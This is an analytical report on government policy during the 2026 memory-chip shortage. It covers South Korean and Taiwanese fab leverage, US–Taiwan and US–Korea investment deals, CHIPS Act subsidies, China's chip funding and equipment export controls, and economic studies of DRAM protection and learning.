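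The United States does not appear to have adopted a price cap, an allocation order, a stockpile or tax relief in response to the memory shortage. The closest measure is the supply certification in the January rule on H200 exports to China. In the House Select Committee on China's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the certification but warned that Chinese orders could still divert scarce HBM from American companies.

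South Korea has the power to do more, because most of Samsung's and SK hynix's fabs are on its territory. Its price stabilisation law lets the government direct production and sales in an emergency. In March 2020 the government banned the export of face masks, required makers to sell 80 per cent of their output through public channels at a fixed price, and limited each person to buying two a week. At least one company stopped production, saying the official price did not cover its costs.

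There is no sign that Seoul has used this power for memory. Its main policies help memory makers, and chip exports bring in far more money than Korean device makers lose. Samsung, the largest of those device makers, also has little reason to complain, since its memory profits far exceed its losses on phones.

China has acted on behalf of its device makers before. After its phone companies complained about memory prices, officials raised the complaints with Samsung in late 2017, and in May 2018 investigators visited the Chinese offices of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The government never announced a penalty. Prices fell from late 2018 as demand weakened, so it is hard to credit the investigation for the drop.

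In 2026 a national programme in China pays buyers 15 per cent of the price of phones, tablets and smartwatches that cost up to 6,000 yuan, up to 500 yuan per device. The programme began in 2025, before the worst of the shortage, to support consumer spending. Like SEMI's proposed credit, it adds to the demand for memory. The government does not seem to have made CXMT hold down its prices for Chinese customers, given the company's recent price increases and its gross margin of almost 90 per cent.

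## Fab capacity in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's government can legally direct memory production in an emergency, and Taiwan's can control which chips TSMC exports. Other countries would need years to replace the fabs in either place. So far both governments have used this leverage mainly to get more fabs built at home and better terms from the US government, and almost never to limit sales.

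### What each country makes

Samsung and SK hynix together earn 67 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue and 47 per cent of its NAND revenue. In the third quarter of 2025 they had about four-fifths of the HBM market, and Micron had the rest. Both companies also run large fabs in China. SK hynix has made roughly 40 per cent of its DRAM in Wuxi, and Samsung a similar share of its NAND in Xi'an. If the Wuxi share still holds, fabs in South Korea make about 55 per cent of the world's DRAM. South Korea's share of HBM is higher because both companies make nearly all of theirs at home.

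Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, by the usual estimate. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuits on a chip. TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025, at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. It also does the advanced packaging for most of the world's AI accelerators, mainly in Taiwan, and the Taiwanese company ASE does some of the packaging that TSMC lacks the capacity for.

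The two industries depend on each other. For SK hynix's newest memory, HBM4, TSMC makes the chip at the bottom of each stack, which controls the DRAM above it. TSMC ships that chip to South Korea, where SK hynix builds the stack and sends it back to Taiwan to be packaged beside a processor. If South Korea stopped shipping HBM, TSMC would have processors it could not finish, and only Micron could supply more HBM. If Taiwan stopped shipping, SK hynix and Samsung would lose most of their HBM customers, though they could use later wafers for ordinary DRAM.

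### Cutting supply instead of demand

When a government cuts its country's chip purchases during a shortage, other buyers take up about 87 per cent of the cut under the assumptions used earlier. A cut in output would be offset far less. Suppose South Korea made its fabs ship 10 per cent less DRAM, a cut equal to 5.5 per cent of world output. Makers elsewhere are already at full capacity, so they could replace only about 3 per cent of the missing chips within a few quarters. World supply would fall by nearly 5.5 per cent, and the price would rise by about 11 per cent.

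At first, South Korean makers would earn about as much as before, since the higher price would make up for the lost sales. But if the limit lasted and other makers built fabs in response, they would replace nearly half of the missing chips, assuming a supply elasticity of 1. The price would then be only 6 per cent higher, and South Korean DRAM revenue would be about 5 per cent lower, a loss of roughly $26 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Micron and CXMT would keep their new fabs after the limit ended.

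The short-run result is also too favourable to South Korea, because price ceilings cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy. The makers would lose volume on those sales without getting a higher price, and might owe compensation for missed deliveries. Many of the customers with ceilings are American hyperscalers, and the US government could retaliate.

### The tools each government holds

| Tool | South Korea | Taiwan | Use so far |
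|---|---|---|---|
| Power, water and permits | Special chip law of 2026 | State science parks that provide land and utilities | Both, to speed up new fabs |
| Tax relief | 20% of large companies' spending on plant | 25% of research spending and 5% of spending on advanced equipment | Both |
| Control of technology and overseas plants | Ministerial approval for taking strategic technology abroad | Review of large foreign investments; newest process stays in Taiwan | Both review projects, but have not stopped a major American one |
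| Export licences for chips | Yes | Yes | Taiwan, against a few Chinese companies and briefly South Africa |

South Korea's National Assembly passed its Semiconductor Special Act on 29 January 2026 by 199 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The act lets the national and local governments pay some or all of the cost of power, water, wastewater plants and roads for a chip cluster. Once the government approves a cluster's development plan, all the necessary permits count as granted. A special account will fund the support until 2036 (The Asia Business Daily, *Semiconductor Special Act Passes National Assembly*, 2026).

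In February 2025 the Assembly raised the older tax credit from 15 to 20 per cent for large and medium-sized chip companies and from 25 to 30 per cent for small ones (The Asia Business Daily's *'5%p Increase in Tax Credit for Semiconductor Companies' K-Chips Act Passed* (2025)). On a $20 billion memory fab, the credit is worth $4 billion to Samsung. At 2026 memory prices Samsung would build the fab without it, so for now the credit mostly adds to profits. It may matter more in the next slump, since memory makers usually postpone new plants in a downturn.

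Faster permits and power are more useful during a shortage because they can bring a fab into production sooner, but they cannot shorten the wait for machines or the months of test runs.

### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan reviews its companies' large foreign investments and has long required TSMC to keep its newest process on the island. In late 2025 officials described a stricter rule, N-2, under which plants abroad must stay two generations behind. The government wants to keep the best engineers and the most valuable work in Taiwan.

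The rule has had little effect on TSMC so far. TrendForce says the company starts each new process in Taiwan anyway, because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams there. TSMC's second Arizona fab should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's October investor call. By then Taiwan will have been making 2-nanometre chips for well over a year.

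Yet 3 nanometres is only one generation behind 2. TSMC's next process, A16, could count as a separate generation, but TSMC presents it as part of the 2-nanometre family. A14, the process after that, is due to enter volume production in 2028. Arizona's schedule therefore fits N-2 only if officials count A16 separately or measure from A14, which is still in development. A Taiwanese government that wanted to slow the move abroad could choose the stricter count, but it would risk a dispute with Washington.

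South Korean companies need ministerial approval to take "national strategic" technology abroad, a category that includes the processes for the most advanced DRAM and NAND. Prosecutors also pursue leaks, and in December 2025 they charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. Such cases can slow a new competitor, which protects South Korean profits but delays extra memory supply for everyone else.

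### Export controls

Taiwan has used export controls a few times. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, on a list of companies that need a licence to receive sensitive goods. That September it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. It suspended them within days, when South Africa agreed to talk. In neither case was Taiwan trying to change how many chips the world bought.

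The US sets the rules on exporting AI accelerators to China, and Taiwan has been slow to back them with its own law. In June, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were still not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Officials wanted more legal tools against smuggling but risked a rebuke from Beijing. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Taiwan's leaders were also uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market. By November, the economy ministry planned to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule under the US-Taiwan trade agreement, according to Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026).

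TSMC responded to Washington's latest rule much faster than Taiwan's government could have changed its own law. The day after the rule took effect, sources said TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers got American licences (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026). Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC can use the wafers from refused orders for other customers.

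South Korea's government has been more reluctant to steer sales. In 2023, when China was considering a ban on Micron's products, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to discourage its memory makers from replacing Micron's sales there. South Korean officials left the decision to the companies.

### What the fabs depend on

Both countries would find it hard to use their fabs against the wishes of the United States and its allies. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. American companies supply much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting layers, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chemicals used in chipmaking. A fab can keep running for a while without new machines, but it needs spare parts, software and service engineers from the same suppliers.

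Washington has extra influence over South Korean companies because of their fabs in China. In 2025 the US government withdrew the open-ended permission that let Samsung and SK hynix send American machines to those fabs, and gave them annual licences for 2026 instead. Lee reported that missing licences for SK hynix's plant in Dalian helped to end Solidigm's New York project, so a single licensing decision affected planned NAND output in both China and the United States.

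The United States also keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and is Taiwan's main arms supplier. Taiwan has no formal defence treaty with Washington and faces a Chinese government that claims the island. A Taiwanese limit on chips for American data centres would therefore damage the relationship Taiwan relies on most for its security.

Export income is another constraint. Samsung and SK hynix took in about $129 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. A year at that rate would equal more than 25 per cent of South Korea's GDP, although some of the revenue comes from chips made in Wuxi, China, and some pays for imported machines and materials. TSMC's revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, and it expects its full-year sales in dollars to rise by about 44 per cent.

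The companies' boards also answer to shareholders. Foreign investors own about 70 per cent of TSMC and roughly half of Samsung and SK hynix. Taiwan's government owns just over 6 per cent of TSMC and can influence it through permits and power supply. But a board that turned away profitable orders to help steer world demand would anger investors.

TSMC uses the scarcity of its capacity for its own purposes. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources saw the company's October call with investors as asserting its bargaining power more openly. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said on the call that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. That attitude leads to more capacity and higher prices for customers, and it gives Taiwan's government little help if it wants to hold back supply.

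### How the threat of an interruption raises demand

Even a hint that South Korea or Taiwan might restrict exports would lead buyers to order more. In July 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers needed. Although the fabs kept running, the spot price of a standard DRAM chip rose by about a fifth within a few weeks before falling back. That scare came when DRAM was plentiful, but in 2026 there are almost no stocks.

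If every buyer built up an extra month's supply of DRAM over a year, demand would rise by about 8 per cent. Under the short-run assumptions, the price would rise by about 16 per cent. Buyers without price ceilings would bear most of that increase.

Announcing an export limit in advance would prompt buyers in the targeted country to stockpile, which would soften the limit's effect. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of American controls, which were introduced that December. It also reported that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

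Accelerators are harder to stockpile because a new generation appears about once a year. A cloud company that feared a blockade of Taiwan would have to order more than it could install and accept that much of the stock would soon be out of date. It might still do so, because no other supplier could replace TSMC.

### Expansion plans

On 29 June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung presented plans for a new chip hub in South Korea's southwest. Samsung and SK hynix will spend 800 trillion won ($519 billion) there and each build two memory fabs, according to *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub* (Yi, 2026). The government also promised to speed up work at Yongin and other sites near Seoul to double memory capacity within five years.

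The companies gave the dates below for Yongin, Cheongju and Pyeongtaek before the June announcement. TSMC's dates come from reports on its investor calls by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) and Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service.

| Project | Company | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| New 3-nanometre lines, Tainan | TSMC | First half of 2027 |
| First Yongin fab | SK hynix | 2027 |
| HBM packaging plant, Cheongju | SK hynix | Around the end of 2027 |
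| Additional 3-nanometre fab, Tainan | TSMC | First half of 2028 |
| Fifth Pyeongtaek fab | Samsung | 2028 |
| First A14 production | TSMC | 2028 |
| Yongin complex | Samsung | Around 2030 or later |
| Four southwestern fabs | Samsung and SK hynix | No firm date |

Only the projects near the top can help buyers in the current shortage, and a fab adds much less than its full capacity in its first year. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre lines in Taiwan to 3 nanometres, which is quicker than building a fab but leaves less capacity for customers of the older process.

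South Korea's other promises are even larger. Samsung said it would invest 2,655 trillion won ($1.72 trillion) in its operations at home (Chen, 2026, *Samsung commits KRW2,655 trillion to future industries, anchoring new Gwangju fab*). That would take about 50 years at the roughly 50 trillion won that Samsung spent on plant and equipment in 2025. The company will spend faster in a boom, but without a timetable the total is a poor guide to how many chips it will make in 2030. Another 392 trillion won is due to go to the central Chungcheong region for HBM packaging plants planned by Samsung and SK hynix, as well as display, battery and medicine plants (The Korea Times, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix to build HBM packaging fabs in Chungcheong region*).

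The target of doubling capacity is risky for Samsung and SK hynix. If South Korean fabs doubled their DRAM output and nobody else expanded, world output would rise by 55 per cent. Demand would have to grow by about 9 per cent a year for five years to absorb the extra output at today's price. If demand did not grow at all, the price would fall by almost 60 per cent, and the South Korean fabs would earn about 17 per cent less from twice as many chips. The companies can reduce this risk by building the shells of fabs first and ordering machines only when customers commit. Meeting the government's target therefore depends on orders, many of them from American hyperscalers.

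South Korea also plans to add to demand. Yi reports that SK Group, GS Group and Naver will spend 550 trillion won (about $357 billion) on AI data centres, building 8.4 gigawatts in a first phase and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. At the $50–60 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's chief executive has quoted, the money would pay for six or seven gigawatts. Equipping the first phase would take DRAM wafers equal to about 8 per cent of one year's world capacity, spread over several years.

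TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. It left that budget unchanged in October even though it raised its sales forecast. Over the next few years it plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about 70 per cent of the new plants would be in Taiwan. Analysts expect its spending to reach about $75 billion in 2027.

### The agreements with Washington

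Taiwan signed an investment deal with the United States on 15 January 2026 (Thompson Hine, 2026). Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, and Taiwan's government will guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further projects. In return, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent and promised duty-free quotas under any future chip tariff, with a reduced rate on imports above a company's quota.

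Those quotas affect how a company divides its production between the two countries. At the long-run limit of 1.5 times American output, a company that makes 100,000 wafers a year in Arizona can import the equivalent of 150,000 from Taiwan duty-free. To supply its American customers entirely duty-free, it has to make at least 40 per cent of their chips in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in January that he wanted to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States.

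Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in February that moving 40 per cent would be impossible. The economy ministry expected Taiwan to have 85 per cent of the two countries' advanced capacity in 2030 and 80 per cent in 2036. The deal sets a sum of money and lets the companies decide how to divide capacity, so both governments can defend it at home. President Trump put TSMC's American investment at $365 billion on 4 December, but TSMC said it was still $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026).

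Taiwan still does not know when it will need the quotas. In June, Cheng asked Washington to settle the quotas and a list of exempt companies and products before imposing a chip tariff, and said the later the tariff came, the better, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency. A wider trade agreement that followed the January deal commits Taiwan to buy $44.4 billion of American liquefied gas and crude oil between 2025 and 2029. It needed review by Taiwan's legislature before taking effect (World Trade Scanner's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*).

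South Korea promised more money, but less of it is for chips. In March its National Assembly voted 226 to 8 to pass a law to carry out $350 billion of investment in the United States, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026). President Trump had threatened to raise the tariff on South Korean goods from 15 to 25 per cent if it did not. The two governments had earlier set aside $150 billion of the total for shipbuilding. They had also limited cash payments to $20 billion a year because South Korea feared that larger payments would weaken the won.

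Washington promised South Korea terms on chips no less favourable than those it gave any partner with at least as much chip trade, most obviously Taiwan. But a quota linked to American memory output would start at zero for Samsung and SK hynix. Samsung's logic fab in Texas would help only if US officials counted its logic wafers towards the company's memory import quota.

The tariffs behind these deals have since changed. In February the Supreme Court ruled against the "reciprocal" tariffs, removing their legal basis. The US government then charged a temporary 10 per cent on imports from all countries, and on 24 July put a 10 per cent duty on Taiwanese goods under Section 301 because Taiwan had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to TechNews' *美公布 301 調查結果，台灣適用稅率 10%* (2026). The November proposals on excess capacity would restore the 15 per cent ceiling for Taiwan,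 as for South Korea, and raise Taiwan's rate to 25 per cent if it misses its targets (TVBS's *產能過剩301調查 對台課15%未達標恐飆25% 報告點名半導體*). Both countries have kept their investment promises while Washington changed the law it used to enforce them.

### Disputes at home

Electricity is the largest obstacle to South Korea's plans. The Yongin sites will need about 15 gigawatts when complete, roughly a sixth of the country's record peak demand. Much of that power would have to come from the coasts over new high-voltage lines, which towns along the routes oppose. Along with the 2025 tax credit, the Assembly passed a law to speed up grid expansion, according to The Asia Business Daily. In January 2026 a Seoul court rejected a suit by residents and environmental groups against Samsung's Yongin complex.

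The southwestern hub is partly an answer to this problem, since the region has more solar and wind power than it can send north. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, named Gwangju as the leading candidate for the company's fabs, citing the city's electricity, water, workers and incentives. The Asia Business Daily reported that the neighbouring province of South Jeolla had campaigned for a "Southern Semiconductor Innovation Belt" since the Special Act passed. Supporters want to spread jobs beyond the capital region. Critics worry that experienced engineers will not move south and that the new sites will divert money and attention from Yongin, which can produce chips sooner.

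South Koreans also argue about working hours and profits. Chipmakers wanted the Special Act to exempt research staff from the 52-hour weekly limit. Lawmakers removed that clause and agreed to deal with it in a separate bill, according to *Semiconductor Special Act Finally Passes After Many Twists and Turns* (2026), a Financial News editorial critical of the delay. In September 2025 SK hynix agreed to share 10 per cent of its operating profit with employees, without an upper limit, and Samsung's workers pressed for similar terms. The Asia Business Daily has compared bonuses of 600 million won (about $390,000), 460 million won and 160 million won within Samsung's chip division. A strike at Samsung would give its workers influence over world memory supply that no foreign buyer has.

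Power and land limit fab expansion in Taiwan. The island shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and imports nearly all its fuel. It holds only about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas, which generates almost half its electricity, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. S&P Global Ratings has projected that TSMC could use 24 per cent of Taiwan's electricity by 2030. In 2023 TSMC dropped a planned site at Longtan after residents protested against losing their land. During the 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating many farms while fabs kept their water.

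The argument over moving production abroad is about security as much as jobs. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to help, an idea they call the "silicon shield". Opposition politicians accuse the government of giving the shield away to Washington. The government replies that the newest processes and most of the capacity will stay in Taiwan, and TSMC's building plans support that claim for the next few years. Some American officials favour production in Arizona because it would make the United States less vulnerable if Taiwan's fabs stopped, which is the same reason it worries Taiwan.

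## Subsidised fabs in the United States and China

The Arizona plants that worry Taiwan exist partly because the US government pays chipmakers to build in the United States. China has subsidised its own chipmakers for longer and on a larger scale. Both governments want more fabs on their territory, mainly for security, and in time these subsidies will increase the number of chips the world buys.

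### What a subsidy does to price and quantity

When a government pays part of the cost of a new fab, chip buyers see no change for three to five years. During construction the chipmaker orders the same machines that other fabs are waiting for, so a subsidised plant in Idaho may delay one in South Korea. Once the plant opens, the extra chips lower the price and buyers everywhere purchase more.

Suppose subsidised fabs add 8 units to a world output of 100. If the long-run elasticity of supply is 1 and buyers' elasticity is 0.5, as assumed earlier, the price falls by about 5 per cent. Other makers then build about 5 units less capacity than they otherwise would, and buyers purchase about 3 units more, so only a third of the subsidised output adds to the world's supply. If the other makers have already built their fabs, the price falls by about 15 per cent and buyers take nearly all 8 units.

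The effect also depends on the size of the subsidy. A payment that makes Idaho exactly as cheap as South Korea gives a memory maker a reason to move a planned fab, but no reason to build an additional one. A larger payment lowers the maker's costs below what they would be anywhere else, so the maker may build additional fabs.

A subsidy is therefore a poor way to reduce the number of AI chips in the world, but it can direct supply to a particular kind of buyer. In December 2024 the Commerce Department proposed up to $275 million for Micron's plant in Manassas, Virginia, which supplies carmakers and industrial companies. The Tech Capital reported in July 2026 that the plant had begun production with a newer process. Data centres buy little memory of this kind, so carmakers do not have to outbid them.

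### Who received the American money

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip plants in the United States and created a 25 per cent tax credit for building and equipping them. Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent in 2025. About 59 per cent of the first $30.7 billion in awards went to advanced logic chips and about 20 per cent to advanced memory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The table gives its figures for the largest awards, with the companies' latest dates.

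| Company | Support, up to | Main sites | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6bn, including loans | Arizona | First fab has produced chips since late 2024; second due in 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9bn | Arizona, Ohio, New Mexico, Oregon | New Arizona fab running; Ohio delayed from 2026 to 2030 |
| Micron | $6.4bn | Idaho, New York, Virginia | Virginia line running; Idaho due in 2027, New York in 2030 |
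| Samsung | $4.7bn | Texas | Taylor fab missed its original 2024 start |
| SK hynix | $1.0bn, including loans | Indiana | HBM packaging due in the second half of 2029 |

By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Intel had received $7.9 billion of that. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 per cent of their awards, because the department pays them only when they reach agreed construction or production milestones. They had completed 24 milestones, all before the contractual deadline, though only about half by the date they originally expected.

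The nine projects that the department added between August 2025 and July 2026 will not ease the shortage of memory or accelerators. Seven produce metals, magnets and other materials, and the other two make or package chips that control electric power.

The department has also cancelled $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress provided for chip research. The cuts affected a programme for advanced packaging, one of the steps that limit accelerator production. GAO found that the department had no detailed plan to replace what it had cancelled.

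For most large fabs, the tax credit is worth more than the grant. Micron promised to spend about $50 billion in the United States by the end of the decade. A 35 per cent credit on that would come to $17.5 billion, nearly three times its $6.4 billion grant. The grant also matters less to Micron than it did when Congress passed the Act. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the company takes in that much from DRAM in about two weeks.

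Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in 2025 that grants of "4% or less" of a project's value would be more appropriate. Micron and TSMC got below that share by promising to invest more, and kept their full awards. Samsung's award remains almost 13 per cent of its planned Texas investment.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted government support for Intel into a shareholding. The government received 9.9 per cent of the company, worth $8.9 billion at the time, in return for $5.7 billion still unpaid from the fab award and $3.2 billion from a defence programme. It can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 per cent.

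The agreement removed the milestones that Intel had not reached. It defined the company's six projects as complete once Intel had spent as much as the award, which it had already done. The department therefore counts the Ohio fab as complete even though Intel expects to open it in 2030 and warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find customers.

The shares give taxpayers a return if Intel recovers, and the extra 5 per cent discourages the company from selling its factories. In exchange, the government gave up its main way of making Intel finish particular plants. As Intel's largest shareholder, it now has a financial interest in persuading American chip designers to order from Intel rather than TSMC.

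### Why the plants are late

TSMC planned to start production at its first Arizona fab in 2024, then announced a delay to 2025, citing a lack of workers who could install chipmaking equipment. It began production in late 2024. It also postponed its second fab, then brought the date forward when customers asked for more AI chips. Samsung moved full production in Taylor, Texas, to 2025 while it waited for its subsidy award, and had no large customer for the fab until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025.

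Micron's New York fab slipped from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. The local county blamed shortages of labour and supplies, and federal officials also had to review Micron's plan to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland. GAO describes an unnamed company that postponed two projects by two years to add another where it could build faster. The description fits Micron, which put a second Idaho fab ahead of New York. Micron expects first wafers from its two Idaho fabs in mid-2027 and late 2028.

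Even with new fabs, the United States still depends on Asian plants for advanced packaging. Nvidia showed the first wafer of Blackwell accelerators from TSMC's Arizona fab in October 2025, but those chips still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged. Amkor received a $407 million award for a packaging plant nearby, but has delayed the plant's opening from 2027 to 2028. Micron's chief executive said in a statement published by Tom's Hardware in July 2025 that the company plans to package HBM in the United States only after it makes enough DRAM wafers there. Until then, DRAM made in Idaho will have to go to Asia for packaging before it can be used in an accelerator.

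Sources disagree about what the 10 per cent target measures. CSIS reports it as the share of Micron's memory to be made in the United States within a decade, up from under 2 per cent. The Commerce Department's original statement, NIST's *Department of Commerce Awards CHIPS Incentives to Micron*, gives it as the American share of the world's advanced memory production in 2035. Micron's own goal is to make 40 per cent of its DRAM in the United States, according to EMSNow's *Micron celebrates official groundbreaking at New York megafab site*. Micron earns 21 per cent of world DRAM revenue, so that would be about 8 per cent of the world total. The 10 per cent target must therefore be the national one.

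### How much more it costs to build in America

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States run from under 10 per cent to CCIA's 50 per cent, partly because they measure different things. The consultancy BCG and the US chip industry's association calculated in 2020 that building and running a fab for ten years cost about 30 per cent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. The association was lobbying for subsidies at the time, and the calculation counted foreign subsidies as part of the gap. In 2025 TechInsights put the cost of processing a wafer in TSMC's Arizona fab less than 10 per cent above Taiwan's, because most of the cost is machines, which sell for about the same price everywhere. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that year that her company paid 5 to 20 per cent more for chips from Arizona.

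The right size for the subsidy depends heavily on which estimate is correct. Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $20 billion to build and another $20 billion to run for ten years, and that the full cost of building the same fab in the United States qualifies for the credit.

| Extra cost in the United States | Extra cost over ten years | 35% tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4bn | $7.7bn |
| 30% | $12bn | $9.1bn |
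| 50% | $20bn | $10.5bn |

If the gap is 10 per cent, the credit pays the company almost twice what it needs. If the gap is 50 per cent, the credit covers about half of it, and the company would also need a grant, a tariff or an insistent customer. A South Korean company also gives up the $4 billion credit it could claim for the same fab at home.

### China's state money

China's main national programme is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion in total. The fund buys shares in chip companies and may get some of the money back, so the total is not comparable with American grants. City and provincial governments add their own funds, cheap land and loans, and the national government exempts makers of advanced chips from income tax for up to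 ten years.

No one knows the full value of this support. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, studied 21 large chip companies around the world and found that governments gave them more than $50 billion from 2014 to 2018. At two Chinese groups, SMIC (a foundry) and Tsinghua Unigroup (then the parent of YMTC), support exceeded 30 per cent of revenue.

Some of the money was wasted. Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in 2020. A foundry in Wuhan called HSMC promised to invest 128 billion yuan and collapsed without making a commercial chip. But YMTC and CXMT survived years of losses and are now the strongest evidence that the policy can create large producers.

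Money still constrains Chinese memory companies. CXMT's parent planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) from its share sale, according to the South China Morning Post's *Will Trump’s new industrial policy make a tough global memory chip shortage*. Bank of America's analysts estimated that Chinese memory companies planned to raise $6 billion in total, a single-digit percentage of global memory investment.

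### What the equipment controls limit

The United States has tried to keep Chinese fabs from making advanced chips by restricting their access to chipmaking machines. Rules introduced in October 2022 restrict sales of American equipment to fabs making logic chips at roughly 16 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres and below, or NAND with 128 or more layers. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. ASML has never shipped China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits in one pass.

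SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by printing each of the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each pass takes time on machines that SMIC cannot easily replace, and a small misalignment between passes ruins chips. SMIC therefore gets fewer wafers from a given number of machines and fewer working chips from each wafer.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator combines two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, and around 80 of these processors fit on a wafer. At the 40 per cent yield the Financial Times reported in February 2025, 1,000 wafers give about 32,000 working processors, enough for 16,000 accelerators. At the 20 per cent yield it reported for a year earlier, they give enough for about 8,000 accelerators. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes its yields.

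Each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM. Huawei stockpiled them, mostly from Samsung, before the December 2024 controls, according to SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT might make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators. At that rate, HBM would limit Huawei's output no matter how many processors SMIC could make. Huawei said the same month that it had developed its own HBM for a new accelerator due in 2026, but did not name the manufacturer.

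Estimates of Chinese output made in 2025 differed by a factor of four.

| Estimate | Ascend accelerators | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 in 2025 | Government assessment, method unpublished |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | About 800,000 in 2025 | Includes processors that TSMC had made earlier |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | About 600,000 of the 910C in 2026 | Company plans |

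Much of the difference between the estimates for 2025 probably comes from stockpiled processors. Huawei had acquired many TSMC-made processors through other companies, and it could keep putting them into accelerators after TSMC stopped the supply. A forecast based on SMIC's fabs alone would miss them. The stockpile runs down as Huawei uses it, so high output in 2025 is weak evidence that SMIC can sustain that level.

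The controls have held back NAND much less. YMTC kept expanding after the United States put it on the Entity List in 2022 by buying equipment from Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to use at least 50 per cent Chinese equipment when they added capacity. Chinese toolmakers thus have the same kind of protected market as Chinese accelerator designers. The same month, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip.

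During a shortage, the controls also affect buyers outside China. A machine that CXMT cannot buy may go to SK hynix, which is also waiting for equipment, so the world's memory capacity may change little, with production only shifting location. But if a Chinese clean room had space for the machine and other makers' clean rooms were full, phone makers everywhere lose the memory it would have produced.

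### What economists have found about protection and subsidies

Supporters of industrial policy say that chipmakers learn by producing, so a country that shelters its makers for a few years can give them a lasting advantage. In *Market Access and International Competition* (1988), Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman tested this idea on 16-kilobit memory chips. They modelled American and Japanese makers whose costs fall as they produce more, and set the model's numbers to match the market between 1978 and 1983. Then they simulated what would have happened if Japan had been fully open to imports.

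In the simulation, Japanese makers could not compete even at home without protection. A closed domestic market gave them the sales they needed to lower their costs, and they became exporters. Japan still lost overall, because its chip buyers lost more from higher prices than its makers gained. When both countries closed their markets in the model, both were worse off.

Baldwin and Krugman adjusted their model to match the historical data, so the match does not confirm its assumptions. They also had to infer how closed Japan's market was. They studied only one generation of chips, which left out any advantage that the 16-kilobit chip gave Japanese makers in later generations. That omission could matter, since Japanese companies dominated DRAM in the mid-1980s.

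Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM chips using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992. In most cases, experience with one generation did little to lower costs in the next, which weakens the argument that a short period of protection creates a permanent leader. A maker learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip a rival made, and the rival's country made no difference. Because rivals together produce far more than any one company, a good part of the learning that a government pays for ends up abroad. But Irwin and Klenow estimated costs from prices using a model, and their data predate both HBM and EUV.

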